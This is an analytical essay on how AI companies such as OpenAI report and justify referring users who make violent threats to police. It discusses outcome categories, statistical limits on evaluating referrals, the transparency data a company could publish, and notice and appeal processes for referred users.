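An arrest doesn't prove that a referral prevented violence, either. OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and Rijo found that it supported this claim with links to two news reports. One concerns a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The referral may have saved the child's life, but the man denies guilt through his lawyer, who also complains that OpenAI supplied the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. After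 54 days in custody, he was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

A company should therefore record what the police found instead of labelling a case a success or a false alarm. It could call a case *corroborated* if evidence outside the chat supported the threat, such as the messages the Palm Beach County man sent to his former girlfriend. It could call a case *contradicted* if the evidence suggested there was no real threat, as with the South Korean man who said he had been joking and whose flat contained no explosives. Many cases would stay *unresolved*, and the company should publish that number too.

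Researchers could in principle test whether referrals prevent violence by comparing referred users with similar users who weren't referred. Suppose 2% of borderline users would commit serious violence without a referral, and a referral halves that to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would need almost three years to make 2,300 referrals, even if every one was borderline. The researchers would also have to find out about later violence by people in many countries.

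### What the published numbers show

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026, but did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned a specific person, or how many users and conversations it had monitored. The only other known figure, an earlier one of 15 to 30 referrals a year, comes from press reporting, which Mint says was based on people familiar with the matter.

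The Brazilian case can't be one of the 200 if the reported dates are right. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he was arrested in June, before the quarter began.

Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news aggregator's account of OpenAI's evidence to the British inquiry, states that the 200 referrals concerned credible and imminent attack planning. The account is weak evidence because it puts the Tumbler Ridge attack in the wrong month. Even if the claim about the referrals is correct, it mostly repeats OpenAI's criterion for making one.

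Mengesha and colleagues explain why raw totals are hard to interpret. A count of AI incidents mixes up how often people report them, how widely people use the system, and how often each use causes harm. Referral counts have a similar problem:

referrals = users × share flagged × share of flagged users referred

A 36-fold rise in referrals, which is within the range that OpenAI's two figures imply, could have different causes. The number of users might have doubled, the share of users flagged tripled, and the share of flagged users referred risen sixfold. Or the number of users and the share flagged might have stayed the same while reviewers became 36 times as likely to refer a flagged user to the police, which would be much more worrying for users' privacy.

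OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. According to Rijo, the report will explain how the company detects and responds to violence and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, bans or error rates, so it can still choose which results to publish.

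OpenAI already publishes exact counts on other subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child abuse reports, in the first half of 2026. The page also lists 146 government requests for content and 620 for other data, but it does not list referrals over threats.

Anthropic's report on government requests for the first half of 2025 gives the number of requests, the accounts affected and how often the company supplied data. Every figure is zero. The table has no row for referrals that Anthropic makes on its own initiative, though one would be simple to add.

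Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI incident-reporting laws in California and New York cover only extreme events, such as catastrophic harm, and don't require public disclosure. Canada's Bill C-34 would require companies to report referral numbers to a regulator, but Parliament has not passed it.

Britain has published annual statistics on Prevent since November 2017, including cases that went no further. That is why outsiders can know that the police judged 87% of referrals unsuitable for Channel. A useful report from a chatbot company would go further and give:

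- the number of active users and monitored conversations in each country
- the number of flags, and how many staff dismissed at each stage
- the typical time from flag to decision, and the time taken in the slowest 5% of cases
- referrals by type of threat, country, receiving agency and whether the user was a minor
- how many referrals relied on an exception to the usual criteria
- what police found, including the number of unresolved cases
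- the size and results of audits, with the upper limit on missed cases
- attacks later linked to a user, and whether the company had flagged that user
- disclosures that contained too much or went to the wrong recipient
- the date of every change to the threshold or the software

For small countries, the company could write "fewer than five" so that readers can't identify the person behind a number. The list reveals nothing about how to avoid detection, but publishing it could distort the company's decisions about whom to refer. The company has a reason to refer more people if newspapers treat a high referral count as proof of vigilance, and fewer if they treat it as proof of spying. Publishing the audit results alongside the count would make either distortion easier to spot.

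### Notice and appeals

A banned user at least knows about the ban and can appeal it. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. Roughly 3% of appeals succeeded, but only about one ban in 28 led to an appeal, so the success rate can't show how many of the unappealed bans were mistaken. The figures also cover every kind of violation, which makes them an even poorer guide to bans over violence.

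A referral is harder to contest because no major American AI company promises to tell the user about it. Prevent has the same problem. It has a unit that investigates complaints, but Rights & Security International reports that, by the government's own account, most people referred never find out about the referral.

Cheon and colleagues recommend giving notice once the danger is over. They would let a company delay or omit notice that would obstruct an investigation, increase the danger or breach a legal duty of confidentiality, but the company would have to record its reasons. An exception like this can easily become permanent, so the log should include dates for reconsidering the delay, perhaps every 90 days. Someone who took no part in the referral should decide whether to continue the delay.

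The notice could contain the same items as a HIPAA accounting and explain how to object. It should not name anyone the user might harm. If the user has written about suicide, a clinician should help decide when and how to send it.

An appeal can't undo a police visit, but it could let a reviewer who had no part in the original decision correct the log, restore the account and tell every agency that received the report that it was mistaken. Under Article 19 of the EU's GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must already normally inform everyone it disclosed the data to. The company can't force the FBI or a foreign police force to delete its copy, but a correction on file could help the person at a border or in a later background check.

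Sending a notice about every dismissed flag would be a mistake. In the worked example, nearly a million people would learn that a stranger had read their messages and considered whether they might kill someone. Many would be alarmed, and some would stop confiding in anyone, human or AI. It is better to tell people about dismissed flags when they ask, as Article 15 of the GDPR generally requires in Europe, and to delete the log entries on time.
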